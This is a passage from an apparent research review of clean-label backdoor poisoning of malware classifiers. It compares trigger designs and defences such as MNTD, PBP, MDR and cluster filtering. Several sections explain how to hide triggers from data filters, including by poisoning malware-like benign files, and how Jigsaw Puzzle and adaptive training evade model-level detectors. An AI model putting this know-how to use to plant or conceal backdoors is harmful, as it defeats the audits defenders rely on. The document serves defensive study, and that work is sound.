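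| Value selector | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 78% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 16% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 70% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 15% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| LowSignedSHAP | 75% / 99% | 89% / 99% | 17% / 99% | 93% / 99% |
| FreqBoundedSigned | 61% / 89% | 95% / 90% | 15% / 84% | 96% / 79% |
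| Quantile95 | 46% / 26% | 94% / 6% | 10% / 23% | 93% / 29% |
| Greedy (CombinedSHAP) | 47% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 7% / 1% | 72% / 3% |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 29% / 4% | 79% / 1% | 11% / 3% | 99% / 10% |
| BenignPrototype | 6% / 0% | 43% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

When the files to poison were chosen at random, triggers that hid well succeeded less often. On EMBER 2018, the filter caught at least 89% of the poisoned files for each of the four selectors that succeeded more than 60% of the time. The greedy selector avoided the filter almost completely but succeeded only 47% of the time, compared with 78% for MinPopulation. BenignPrototype hid equally well but hardly worked, probably because its values were so ordinary that the model learned little from them.

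Poisoning benign files that resemble malware let triggers hide with much less loss of attack success. On EMBER 2018, the greedy trigger's success rate rose from 60% to 89% of MinPopulation's, with no loss of stealth. On EMBER2024, CorrCountAbsSHAP succeeded as often as CountAbsSHAP, and Isolation Forest found only 10% of its poisoned files instead of all of them. CorrCountAbsSHAP was less dependable on EMBER 2018, where its success rate averaged 79% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

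The other two filters gave broadly similar results. With malware-like files, HDBSCAN found 64% to 77% of the poison from MinPopulation and CountAbsSHAP, but 27% to 44% of the poison from CorrCountAbsSHAP and Quantile95. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% of the poison from the first pair and 1% to 10% from the second.

Spectral signatures did far better against rare values than in 2021, even though Utomo and colleagues used the method to remove only 2% of the files. This is possibly because they standardised the features first. Without that step, a feature with very large numbers, such as file size in bytes, can dominate the direction of greatest variation and hide a pattern in the others. If so, the trigger looked stealthy in earlier results partly because of how the defender prepared the data.

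The researchers tested only LightGBM and feature vectors. They also measured attack success and poison recall separately, and did not report how well each attack worked after filtering and retraining. MinPopulation's 98% success rate on EMBER 2018 would probably fall close to zero, as it did in the 2021 experiment, if a company removed all the poisoned files.

### Why the choice of files matters

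The idea of poisoning benign files that resemble malware came from an earlier paper, *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which argued that these files make the backdoor stronger than other benign files do. Wang, Feng and colleagues measured resemblance in several ways, including the distance between feature values and the similarity of the features' contributions to the classifier's output. Utomo and colleagues adopted a version of the measure that compares distributions.

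The training calculation shows why this helps. Classifiers with two classes usually learn by minimising log loss. For a benign file to which the model gives a malware probability of $p$, the loss and its slope with respect to the logit $z$ are

$$L = -\ln(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p.$$

The slope measures how strongly the file pulls the model towards a benign answer. Once the model has learned the usual signs of harmless software, a typical benign file might have $p = 0.02$ and exert almost no pull. The model already classifies it correctly, so learning the trigger would help little. A benign file that looks like malware might have $p = 0.6$ and pull 30 times as hard. The trigger is one of the few things such files have in common, so learning it is an efficient way to fit their labels.

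This gives the attacker two separate controls, the trigger's values and the choice of files that carry it. The values largely determine whether a filter detects the poisoned files, and the choice of files determines how much the model relies on the trigger. In the 2021 experiments, the attacker chose files at random, so the main way to strengthen a small trigger was to use rarer values, which also made it easier to find. An attacker who chooses malware-like files can keep the common values, because the rest of the file strengthens the trigger.

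Tian and colleagues argued that triggers work best in empty regions, and they apply similar reasoning to the choice of files. In their simplified example, a rare trigger value has little effect in files that otherwise look benign, because the model already classifies them correctly. The strongest backdoor needs both a rare value and files unlike other benign ones.

A greedy trigger on malware-like files uses common values instead of rare ones, but results from Utomo and colleagues suggest that this weakens the backdoor less than Tian and colleagues expected. In practice, a greedy trigger combines many common values, and the combination is much rarer than any one of them. The model can respond to the combination without changing how it treats each value alone.

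On EMBER2024, malware-like files raised the greedy trigger's success rate tenfold, even though the method for choosing values was the same. Ordinary evasion is unlikely to explain this result.

The success of the attack depends on how the attacker measures a benign file's resemblance to malware. Tian and colleagues compared poisoning the benign files closest to malware by simple distance with poisoning files from the most atypical 1% of the benign set, as judged by a classifier. Against a neural network, an eight-feature greedy trigger succeeded 74% of the time without any poisoning, 53% with 300 poisoned files chosen by distance, and 86% with 300 chosen for being atypical.

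Poorly chosen files can therefore make an attack less effective. When Tian and colleagues added more typical benign files, up to 10,000, the backdoor tended to weaken. Adding atypical files had a less pronounced effect. This may explain why one of the 2021 attacks on the neural network became less successful as the number of randomly chosen poisoned files increased.

### Making benign files look like malware

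An attacker may not have enough benign files that naturally resemble malware. Xin and colleagues made their own by adding up to 20,000 bytes to benign programs, using a genetic algorithm to find bytes that raised the detector's malware score. The algorithm started with random bytes, kept the versions with the highest scores, and combined and altered them over 50 rounds. They then added the trigger to a different part of each file.

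The attack targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger alone succeeded about 5% of the time. With the altered files, it succeeded 65% or 73% of the time, depending on where the extra bytes went. Against a newer version of the network, the success rate rose only from 10% to 14%.

A benign file that looks too much like malware may receive a malicious label, so the attack needs files that the target classifier scores as suspicious but antivirus scanners do not flag. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 files of each type to VirusTotal. The detector gave these files an average malware score of about 0.85, but five or more scanners flagged only 1% of them. That share rose to 97% when the genetic algorithm started with bytes from real malware instead.

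A file with fewer than five detections can still be left out of a training set. EMBER2024's rules, for example, discard files with one to four detections. The files in this experiment received about 0.5 detections on average, so up to half of them could have had at least one. An attacker might have to submit extra files to replace the discarded ones.

Malware-like files can also evade filters that expect poisoned examples to be easy to learn. Anti-Backdoor Learning is one such filter. It sets aside the training files on which the model's loss falls fastest, because a model often learns a backdoor sooner than its ordinary task. When Xin and colleagues set it to isolate 1% of the files, it caught none of the 320 poisoned files for MalConv and eight for the newer network. The altered files were hard for the model to classify as benign, so their loss did not consistently fall early.

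The same property could make them detectable by a different check. A defender could hold back any file with a benign label that a trusted model confidently classifies as malware, much as Turner and colleagues ranked images by how poorly their labels fitted. Neither Utomo and colleagues nor Xin and colleagues tried this. The drawback is that it would also hold back unusual benign files, from which a classifier learns to avoid false alarms.

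### Why sparse feature spaces leave room to hide

Malware features often have a wide range of possible values, but most files use only a few of them. Tian and colleagues give the example of features that can run from 0 to 65,535. On a smaller scale, most programs have only a handful of writable sections, while a few have dozens. With thousands of such features, most possible combinations of values appear in no file.

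Because of this sparsity, an attacker who uses an empty region needs very few poisoned files, such as the 30 that Tian and colleagues used on EMBER. Thirty files also could not count as a cluster under the 2021 settings, because HDBSCAN required at least 3,000.

Sparsity also makes unusual files common. One program may have a typical size and typical imports but an unusually large number of URLs, and another may be unusual in a different feature. A filter that examines all features at once will find many such programs, so a trigger with a few odd values does not stand out among them. Severi and colleagues similarly point out that benign software is varied enough to naturally contain many dense groups, such as versions of the same program, so a filter cannot easily tell which group an attacker created.

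Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences against their attack, using 30 poisoned files for EMBER and 100 for Android apps. Five failed, including Isolation Forest and a clustering method. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal data and flags data it reconstructs badly, helped to varying degrees on Android apps but consistently failed on EMBER. Isolation Forest had easily found the 2021 poison because of its rare values, so detection seems to depend on the number of poisoned files and the filter's setup as well as the values.

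Tian and colleagues tested whether sparsity was the cause by removing much of it. They replaced extreme values with less extreme ones, divided features with very many values into 100 segments, and merged sparsely populated segments with a neighbour. In their preferred version, each remaining segment had to hold at least 8% of the files. The neural network's accuracy on clean files was still 99.2%, slightly below the original.

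After compression, a small number of poisoned files no longer produced a backdoor in the EMBER classifier, even though the attacker knew about the defence and used the compressed data to design the attack. Larger amounts of poison still worked. With more than 2,000 poisoned files, accuracy on triggered malware could fall below 42%, but the autoencoder now raised it to 95%, while accuracy on clean files fell to 97.7%. For Android apps, whose features are either present or absent, the researchers could do little more than delete rare features, and compression alone helped only modestly.

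Compression is less promising against a greedy trigger. It removes the rare values that the strongest independent triggers depend on, but a greedy trigger uses common values, and many of those would survive. An attacker could place those values in malware-like files and still have a fairly strong backdoor, without needing the empty regions that compression removes.

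## Tests of the trained model, and a backdoor built to pass them

Isolation Forest missed the greedy trigger because the poisoned training files looked ordinary. A company can also test the finished classifier. Yang and colleagues did this with MNTD, which uses a model's outputs to check for backdoors, and could usually tell classifiers with the greedy backdoor from clean ones. They then designed a backdoor called Jigsaw Puzzle, which MNTD could not detect. A later method, PBP, greatly weakened both attacks by retraining the model.

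### How MNTD works

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* treats the search for backdoors as a classification task in which each example is a whole model. The defender needs a small set of clean data and works in four steps:

1. Train thousands of small "shadow" models on the same task as the suspect model. Half are clean, and half have backdoors with random triggers.
2. Give every shadow model the same few inputs, called queries, and join its outputs into one list of numbers.
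3. Train a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to tell from this list whether a model has a backdoor. Adjust the queries at the same time, so that clean and backdoored models answer them as differently as possible.
4. Give the suspect model the same queries and pass its answers to the meta-classifier.

To create a random backdoor, the defender changes an input $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\bigl((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\bigr),$$

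where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, $t$ holds the trigger's values, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original shows through. A sticker on a stop sign has a small mask and $\alpha = 0$, while a faint pattern over a whole picture has a mask of 1 everywhere and $\alpha$ close to 1. Each shadow model gets its own random settings, including a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. The meta-classifier therefore learns from many different backdoors, and the defender does not have to guess which one the attacker chose.

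The defender has the shadow models' weights, which are needed to adjust the queries. MNTD needs only the suspect model's answers to those queries, so it is a black-box tool.

The original experiments tested MNTD on classifiers for images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. With 2,048 shadow models of each kind and ten queries, the average AUC was 0.97. MNTD also detected backdoors unlike any in its shadow models, such as one that shifts every class to the next. AUCs were lower, at 0.81 to 0.90, when the suspect model had an unfamiliar architecture, but that test also used far fewer shadow models. Preparing MNTD for one image task took about 14 hours on a single graphics card, and each check then took under three milliseconds.

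### MNTD against the 2021 attack

Yang and colleagues applied MNTD to the stealthiest version of the 2021 attack, the greedy trigger built from the 17 features that an attacker can set independently. The suspect models were tree-based classifiers trained on EMBER. They trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models on 2% of the clean training data, and tested MNTD on 128 clean models and 128 models backdoored at a 4% poisoning rate.

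MNTD's AUC averaged 0.919 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.052. Without query adjustment, it was 0.800. Even if the poisoned files look ordinary, the backdoor has to change how the classifier treats malware with the trigger, and MNTD can detect that change without seeing the training data.

The design helped the defender in two ways. The poisoning rate was four times the one Severi and colleagues had used to test their data filters. At 1%, this kind of trigger succeeded only 17% of the time against LightGBM, and such a weak backdoor would probably be harder to detect, but Yang and colleagues did not test MNTD at that rate. They also told the defender which 35 features an attacker can change, so all the random triggers came from those features. They considered this reasonable because the list is common knowledge.

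### A backdoor for one malware family

The 2021 backdoor lets any malware that carries the trigger pass as benign, but most attackers only need this for their own programs. Yang and colleagues expected a backdoor with a narrower effect to leave a smaller trace in the model.

Jigsaw Puzzle is a backdoor designed to protect a single malware family, a group of related malicious programs. The classifier should call a malicious file benign only when the file has both the trigger and the traits that the family's programs already share. It should still detect unrelated malware with the trigger added.

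To find such a trigger, the attacker trains a practice classifier and alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the classifier on files that contain it. A good trigger makes the chosen family pass as benign, doesn't change how the classifier labels other files, and uses few features. The attacker then poisons benign files with the final trigger, as in the 2021 attack.

In Jigsaw Puzzle, unlike in the 2021 attack, the attacker tries out each version of the trigger on a poisoned model. However, the attacker does not use this step to check what MNTD or a SHAP explanation would show about the model.

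Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network for Android apps. They drew the training set from a collection of about 150,000 apps and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 100 apps. The attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of the malware it was meant to protect, depending on the family. It also succeeded on 9% to 66% of other malware, so some of the backdoors were not very selective.

MNTD could barely distinguish these models from clean ones, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.57 across three malware families and several versions of the test. Some versions used only features that the attacker could add to an app by inserting code from benign apps. Giving MNTD the exact list of these 2,171 features did not help.

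### A fairer comparison

The two experiments differed in many ways besides whether the backdoor protected only one family, so the drop from 0.919 to about 0.5 does not isolate the effect of that restriction. Yang and colleagues also tested MNTD on a conventional Android backdoor that protects any malware, which is a fairer baseline. The table gives AUCs with query adjustment, and the Jigsaw Puzzle column covers the main test on three families.

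| | 2021 greedy attack | Conventional Android backdoor | Jigsaw Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Windows programs | Android apps | Android apps |
| Classifier | Decision trees | Neural network | Neural network |
| Poisoning rate | 4% | Not stated | 0.1–0.2% |
| Features in MNTD's random triggers | 35 changeable features | Features most typical of benign apps | Any feature |
| Models tested | 128 clean, 128 backdoored | 256 clean, 256 backdoored | 256 clean, 256 backdoored |
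| AUC | 0.919 | 0.960 | 0.52–0.55 |

The baseline shows that MNTD can work on Android classifiers, so the change of file type and model does not explain why MNTD failed against Jigsaw Puzzle. Other differences from the baseline could explain it. The baseline's poisoning rate may have been much higher. Its trigger also came from the features most typical of benign apps, and MNTD was trained on triggers from the same group, whereas against Jigsaw Puzzle it had to cover all 10,000 features.

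The results for individual families also cast some doubt on the explanation Yang and colleagues favour, that the backdoor evades MNTD mainly because it is selective. The trigger for the Leadbolt family worked on only 9% of other malware, while the trigger for Tencentprotect worked on 50%. If selectivity were the main reason, the Tencentprotect backdoor should have been easier to detect, but the AUCs were almost the same, at 0.545 and 0.533. Yang and colleagues conclude that partial selectivity is enough. But 0.1% poisoning may leave too small a trace for MNTD to detect, whether or not the backdoor is selective. Testing a conventional backdoor at the same poisoning rate would help to settle this.

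The researchers tried three other detectors. STRIP mixes a suspicious input with many clean ones and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, as it might if a trigger were overriding everything else. Its AUC was 0.80 against the conventional backdoor but below 0.49 against Jigsaw Puzzle. Activation clustering looks for separate groups in a network's internal responses to the training data, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. Both missed Jigsaw Puzzle, but this is weak evidence of stealth because they were also unreliable on clean models. Activation clustering flagged unpoisoned malware data, and Neural Cleanse found similar "triggers" in clean and backdoored models.

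### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a white-box method intended to remove backdoors from neural networks when the defender doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate. It requires clean data, on which the defender first trains a new network while making its internal activations resemble those of the suspect network. The parts that receive the largest updates during this training are the most likely to carry the backdoor.

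The defender then adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and retrains it on the clean data. In some updates, the defender reverses the direction of change for the suspicious parts to make them unlearn the backdoor. The table shows results for poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%.

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean files before | Accuracy on clean files after |
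|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 greedy attack, EMBER | 99% | 15–18% | 99% | 96–97% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, Android | 83–99.9% | 0.9–13% | 99% | 97% |

Nguyen and colleagues also tried five simpler ways of retraining the network. None reduced the 2021 attack's success below 99%, but three substantially weakened Jigsaw Puzzle in some settings. Jigsaw Puzzle was therefore easier to remove, even though it was harder for MNTD to detect.

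Part of this difference comes from ordinary evasion. Up to 90% of malware with the 2021-style trigger already fooled a clean network, so removing the backdoor completely could still leave an attack success rate of 90%. This is in line with what Tian and colleagues had found for greedy triggers. The Jigsaw Puzzle trigger had almost no effect on a clean network, so removing that backdoor stops the attack.

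PBP reduced the 2021 attack's success far below 90% because it made the network more likely to classify files as malicious, including benign ones. Accuracy on EMBER fell by about 2.5 percentage points, and half the test files are benign. If all the extra errors were false alarms, the network would now flag about one benign file in 20, whereas Anderson and Roth kept their baseline's false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. Further training recovered some of the lost accuracy on the Android network.

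The clean data may also be hard to obtain. The main experiments used 10% of the training data, or 60,000 files for EMBER, although PBP also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle with 1%, or 983 apps. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that third-party labelling could help ensure the data is clean, but it would not expose clean-label poisoning.

### Why passing one test says little about another

Research on image classifiers shows the same pattern across more attacks. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared the traces left by ten backdoor attacks in three places:

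- **The input:** how much the trigger changes the picture.
- **The internal representation:** how clearly the network separates pictures with the trigger from clean ones.
- **The parameters:** how far the backdoor depends on a few influential parts of the network.

No attack left the smallest trace in all three places measured: the input, the internal representation and the parameters. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the average rank correlation between input and parameter measurements was −0.24, so attacks that changed the picture less tended, if anything, to leave a clearer trace in the parameters. The correlation between the internal representation and the parameters was +0.35, which is too low for one measurement to replace the other.

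Tajalli and colleagues also warn that a backdoor can leave little trace because it barely works. Many of their measurements require the trigger, which an auditor would not have.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, attacked neural networks that identify how a radio signal encodes data. They used SHAP to find the stretch of signal that most influenced the network's answer, then filled it with values based on typical signals from the target class. They tested this trigger against several kinds of defence and compared it with two triggers from earlier research.

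| Trigger | Activation clustering, detection rate | Neural Cleanse, anomaly score | STRIP, reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-guided | 8% | 0.92–1.13 | 54% |
| First comparison | 29% | 1.1 | 60% |
| Second comparison | 72% | 2.6 | 95% |

Lower numbers mean a trigger is harder to detect, and a Neural Cleanse score above 2 normally counts as suspicious. The SHAP-guided trigger was the hardest to detect with activation clustering, but it did about as well as the first comparison trigger against Neural Cleanse and only slightly better against STRIP.

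SHAP probably does not explain the results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (2026), the same researchers made a trigger from a power amplifier's distortion, without using SHAP, and reported the same Neural Cleanse range and STRIP figure. The advantage against activation clustering is also hard to attribute to SHAP, because the three attacks differed in more than the trigger's position. The attacker also changed the poisoned signals' labels, so this was not a clean-label attack. None of the three defences computes SHAP values for the backdoored model.

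### What a warning means when backdoors are rare

Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Backdoored models are probably much rarer in practice, so a model that MNTD flags would be less likely to have a backdoor than one flagged in the test.

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have backdoors and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

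$$\frac{90}{90 + 990} \approx 8\%.$$

In a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 90% of the same detector's warnings would be correct. The detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of clean models for half its warnings to be correct when only one model in 100 has a backdoor.

The AUC does not determine these error rates, but they can be estimated from it if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. In that case, 90% detection with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965, close to MNTD's result on the conventional Android backdoor. An AUC of 0.919 corresponds to about 84% detection with 16% false alarms, and only 5% of flagged models would then have a backdoor.

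False alarms also matter when deciding whether to repair a model. If a company used PBP on all 1,080 flagged models, it would reduce the accuracy of 990 clean ones for no benefit. It could instead run a second test on the flagged models. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 45% of the models flagged twice would have backdoors. Two tests that look for the same trace are unlikely to be independent, so the second should look for something different.

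Passing the test is more informative in this example. Of the 8,920 models that the detector does not flag, ten have backdoors, so a pass lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. The risk falls this much only for backdoors that the detector can usually catch. MNTD did little better than guessing against Jigsaw Puzzle, so a pass would leave the risk of that backdoor almost unchanged.

### What the attacker knows and who moves last

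The researchers behind MNTD also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the queries and every weight in the meta-classifier. This attacker controls the training of the backdoored model and minimises

$$L_{\text{train}} + \lambda L_{\text{mal}},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the usual training loss, $L_{\text{mal}}$ is MNTD's score for the model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers that look clean to MNTD. The attacker could always evade detection this way, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success.

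In a more robust version of MNTD, the defender gives the meta-classifier new random weights after the attacker has finished the model, then adjusts only the queries. The attacker can train the model against a random meta-classifier but cannot know which one the defender will use. Under attack, this version's AUC averaged 0.89 across nine tests, ranging from 0.76 to 0.97. Drawing new weights takes little extra compute because the defender can reuse the shadow models. An attacker who trained against many random meta-classifiers might do better, but the experiments did not test this.

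An attacker who can only submit benign files has less control, because the company chooses the training loss. That attacker could still train practice models, run MNTD on them and keep the trigger with the lowest scores. Jigsaw Puzzle already uses a practice model, so this would be a natural extension. Yang and colleagues did not test it, and their attack evaded MNTD without optimising against it.

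The defender in Yang and colleagues' experiments did not adapt either. They trained MNTD on shadow models with random triggers, not on backdoors designed for one malware family. They suggest that a defender could scan for selective backdoors one family at a time, but an attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups and giving each its own trigger. They also suggest removing family-specific features, which would make selective backdoors harder to build. They tested neither defence.

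With a malware classifier, the attacker and the company that trains it may each be able to respond to what the other does. Poisoned files may stay in the company's archive for years, so the company can re-examine them with methods that did not exist when the attacker submitted them. It can also change its tests each time it retrains the classifier. The attacker can submit new files before the next retraining, and may only need the backdoor to work until the malware has spread.

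## Whether attributions can find a trigger that attributions chose

The third step in the argument from malware classifiers to language models is that a trigger made of ordinary-looking values escapes the checks auditors use. The greedy trigger escaped the data filters that Severi and colleagues tried in 2021. Two later filters use feature importance, the same kind of information the attacker used. One worked well against the 2021 attack on EMBER, and the other against a similar attack on classifiers of network traffic. In tests on image classifiers, people who looked at attributions without knowing what they were searching for did much worse.

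### Why the attacker's choice of features helps the defender

A trigger has to outweigh everything else in a malicious file, so the 2021 attacker built it from features that strongly influence the classifier. A defender can rank features by importance too. If all 17 features of a trigger are among the 32 most important, the defender can narrow the search to those 32, more than half of which belong to the trigger.

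However, knowing which features to inspect is not enough. When Utomo and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on the 32 most important features, it still missed almost every file with the greedy trigger, which avoids unusual values. A better filter would look for a combination of values that many files share and that makes malware look benign. The attacker cannot avoid either property, because the classifier will not learn the trigger unless every poisoned file carries the same combination, and the trigger has to make malware look benign to work.

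### Finding the values that poisoned files share

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, used both properties in a filter called MDR. It works on the training data before the company trains its final classifier:

1. Remove features that hardly vary between files.
2. Use SHAP on a surrogate classifier to find the feature values that push each file strongly towards benign. File $i$ then becomes a short list of feature–value pairs, $D_i = \{(f_1, v_1), \ldots, (f_n, v_n)\}$.
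3. Link the files in a network. The strength of the link between two files is the number of pairs they share, $|D_i \cap D_j|$.
4. Divide the network into groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of files with strong links to one another and weak links to the rest.
5. Take the values that hold each group together, insert them into malware, and run the surrogate on the result. The group whose values lower the malware scores the most is the suspicious one.
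6. Work out the trigger from that group's shared values, and delete every file that contains it.

In the last step, MDR tries different combinations of the shared values and gives each combination $t$ the score

$$\text{Score}_t = \frac{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ inside the suspicious group}}{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ outside it}}.$$

Suppose the suspicious group contains 6,500 files, of which 6,000 are poisoned. Having two writable sections is common in all kinds of files, so that value might occur in 6,300 files inside the group and 90,000 outside, for a score of 0.07. The full trigger might occur in 6,000 files inside and 100 outside, for a score of 60. Each value of a greedy trigger is common, but MDR counts the whole combination, which is rare outside the poisoned files.

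According to the abstract of *Make Data Reliable*, MDR removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned files and less than 0.1% of the clean ones across several datasets and attack settings. MDR's published code covers both the greedy and the independent triggers from the 2021 attack on EMBER, and also poisoned PDF documents. A greedy trigger makes some mistaken deletions inevitable, because at least one real file always matches it.

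The result for independent triggers also bears on whether a backdoor shows up in explanations. Wang, Liu and colleagues assumed that a trigger's values push strongly towards benign. In a clean classifier, that is true of the greedy trigger but not of one made with CountAbsSHAP, which tends to select values that have little effect. Those values should push strongly towards benign only once a classifier has learned the backdoor. If the surrogate was trained on the poisoned files, as it would be when a company has no other data, poisoning probably made the trigger easier to see in the SHAP values. This is closer to an audit of explanations than anything in the 2021 experiments, although a program examined the explanations, and they were for benign training files instead of malware carrying the trigger.

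MDR may do worse against triggers chosen in another way. Tian and colleagues picked features on which nearly all files fall into the same narrow range, and MDR's first step could discard those features. If the company's final classifier still used them, MDR would not have examined the trigger. Their attack also needed only 30 poisoned files, which might be too few to form a separate group. The assumption that a trigger must use important features therefore fits the 2021 attack better than clean-label attacks in general.

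### Admitting files to training in order of loss

Two of the researchers behind the 2021 attack, Giorgio Severi and Alina Oprea, later worked on a defence against clean-label backdoors in security classifiers. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), by Severi, Boboila and colleagues, presents a filter that needs no trusted data and works with any type of classifier. The filter ranks features with a decision tree instead of SHAP. The tree splits the data on one feature at a time, and the features that best separate benign files from malicious ones rank highest.

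The defender keeps the most important features and uses the OPTICS clustering algorithm to group benign examples with similar values for those features. The defender assumes that the largest cluster is clean, trains a classifier on it and all the malicious examples, then measures the classifier's average log loss on each remaining cluster. If the classifier gives every example in a cluster a 2% probability of being malicious, the loss is 0.02. If it gives every example a 30% probability, the loss is 0.36.

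The defender adds the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, 5% of the clusters at a time, and retrains the classifier after each addition. Clusters unlike the accepted data keep ranking last. The defender stops when 80% of the clusters are in the training set and discards the rest.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested the filter on network traffic, where a classifier had to recognise computers controlled by the Neris botnet. The attack was a later clean-label backdoor that also used feature importance to choose its trigger. They reduced about 1,100 features to four before clustering. With a gradient-boosted classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, discarding the suspicious clusters cut the attack's success rate to 6.5% or less. The final classifier flagged no more than 0.21% of benign traffic as malicious. However, discarding whole clusters also removes clean data, which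 can make a classifier less accurate.

Patching is a gentler alternative in which the defender keeps the examples in the suspicious clusters but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the accepted data. The table gives attack success rates for the gradient-boosted classifier.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Discarding | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% |
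| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% |

Patching usually left more of the backdoor in place than discarding did, but it caused fewer false alarms. With 0.1% poisoning, for example, the false-alarm rate was 0.08% for patching and 0.21% for discarding. Patched examples stay in the training set with benign labels, so any trigger values outside the overwritten features can still influence the classifier.

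The defender did not need to use the attacker's measure of feature importance. The figures in the table are averages over attacks in which features were chosen with either SHAP or a decision tree, while the defender always used a decision tree. Different measures probably agree on many of the top features, so keeping the attribution method secret would not protect an attacker much.

Older methods that did not narrow the features failed on the same traffic data. When a neural network's training set contained 7,152 poisoned examples, the 1,000 examples that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious included 54 poisoned ones on average, compared with about 50 expected from random selection. Activation clustering found no poisoned examples at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%.

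The new filter had weaknesses too. With a neural network instead of decision trees, 11% to 32% of the poisoned examples passed the filter. The network's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number (100% is perfect), was only 46% to 65% after filtering. The researchers also tried a stealthier trigger that preserved the usual relationships between traffic features, and 31% to 65% of its poisoned examples passed the filter for the gradient-boosted classifier. They argue that this matters less than it might seem, because a stealthy trigger is weaker to begin with.

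### What an adaptive attacker would give up

An attacker who knows about the filter could try to avoid it. Severi, Boboila and colleagues consider four ways of doing so, and argue that each has a cost:

- **Using less important features.** The trigger would lie outside the features that the defender clusters. The attacker would need many such features that they can also change freely, and the classifier would probably respond to them less.
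- **Placing poison in the largest cluster.** The defender accepts that cluster without checking it. The attacker would have to estimate where benign data is densest and still end up with a trigger that works.
- **Using several triggers.** The poisoned files would spread over many clusters. The classifier would see each trigger less often and learn it less well.
- **Adding noise.** The attacker could submit many odd benign files with an even higher loss than the poisoned ones, so that the poison falls within the accepted 80%. This is easier to do, but it means altering much more of the training data, which is itself conspicuous.

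These are arguments, not experimental results. The greedy method already moves partway towards the largest cluster because it prefers common values. Severi, Boboila and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well an attack aimed at dense regions would work.

Poisoning benign files that resemble malware made hidden triggers much stronger against Isolation Forest, but it could backfire against a filter that admits low-loss clusters first. These files have a high loss, so the filter would probably admit them last.

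### Planted and pre-existing weaknesses

Both filters assume that the classifier's mistake comes from poisoned training data. The earlier tests on clean networks showed that this is largely untrue for some triggers. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested the 2021 attack on EMBER and found that triggered malware often fooled unpoisoned classifiers. A poisoned classifier detected 3.42% of the triggered malware, and an unpoisoned one detected 3.57%.

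A weakness is planted if poisoning created it, and pre-existing if a clean classifier already has it. Let $e_c$ be the share of triggered malware that a clean classifier misses and $e_b$ the share that the poisoned classifier misses. The part that poisoning added is

$$e_b - e_c.$$

If the two figures from Ho and colleagues describe the same trigger and type of classifier, poisoning raised the attack's success rate by 0.15 percentage points (96.58% − 96.43%). In that case, the attacker could have skipped the poisoning and just added the trigger to their malware. By contrast, nearly all of Jigsaw Puzzle's success came from poisoning, because its trigger had almost no effect on a clean network.

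Ho and colleagues used a defence called Nested Training, which trains an ensemble of classifiers and removes suspicious training files. It relies on poisoned files being unusually sensitive to noise. A backdoored classifier's answer on a poisoned file tends to change when random changes disturb a few of the trigger's values. Its answer on a benign file is less likely to change, because many other features support the file's label. Nested Training raised detection of triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%.

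Nested Training also raised detection from 3.57% to 93.2% when the training data had not been poisoned, so deleting poisoned files cannot explain that improvement. It may have removed ordinary benign files that led the classifier to treat the trigger's values as evidence that a file is benign, or made the classifier depend less on a small set of features. Either way, it repaired a weakness without anyone having to identify the cause.

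If most of the weakness existed before the poisoning, an audit that looks for signs of tampering could leave the company no safer. Suppose the auditor finds and deletes every poisoned file, and the company retrains its classifier. The triggered malware would still pass, even though the auditor could truthfully report that nobody had tampered with the new classifier. MNTD would also have difficulty detecting the weakness, because its clean shadow models would have it too.

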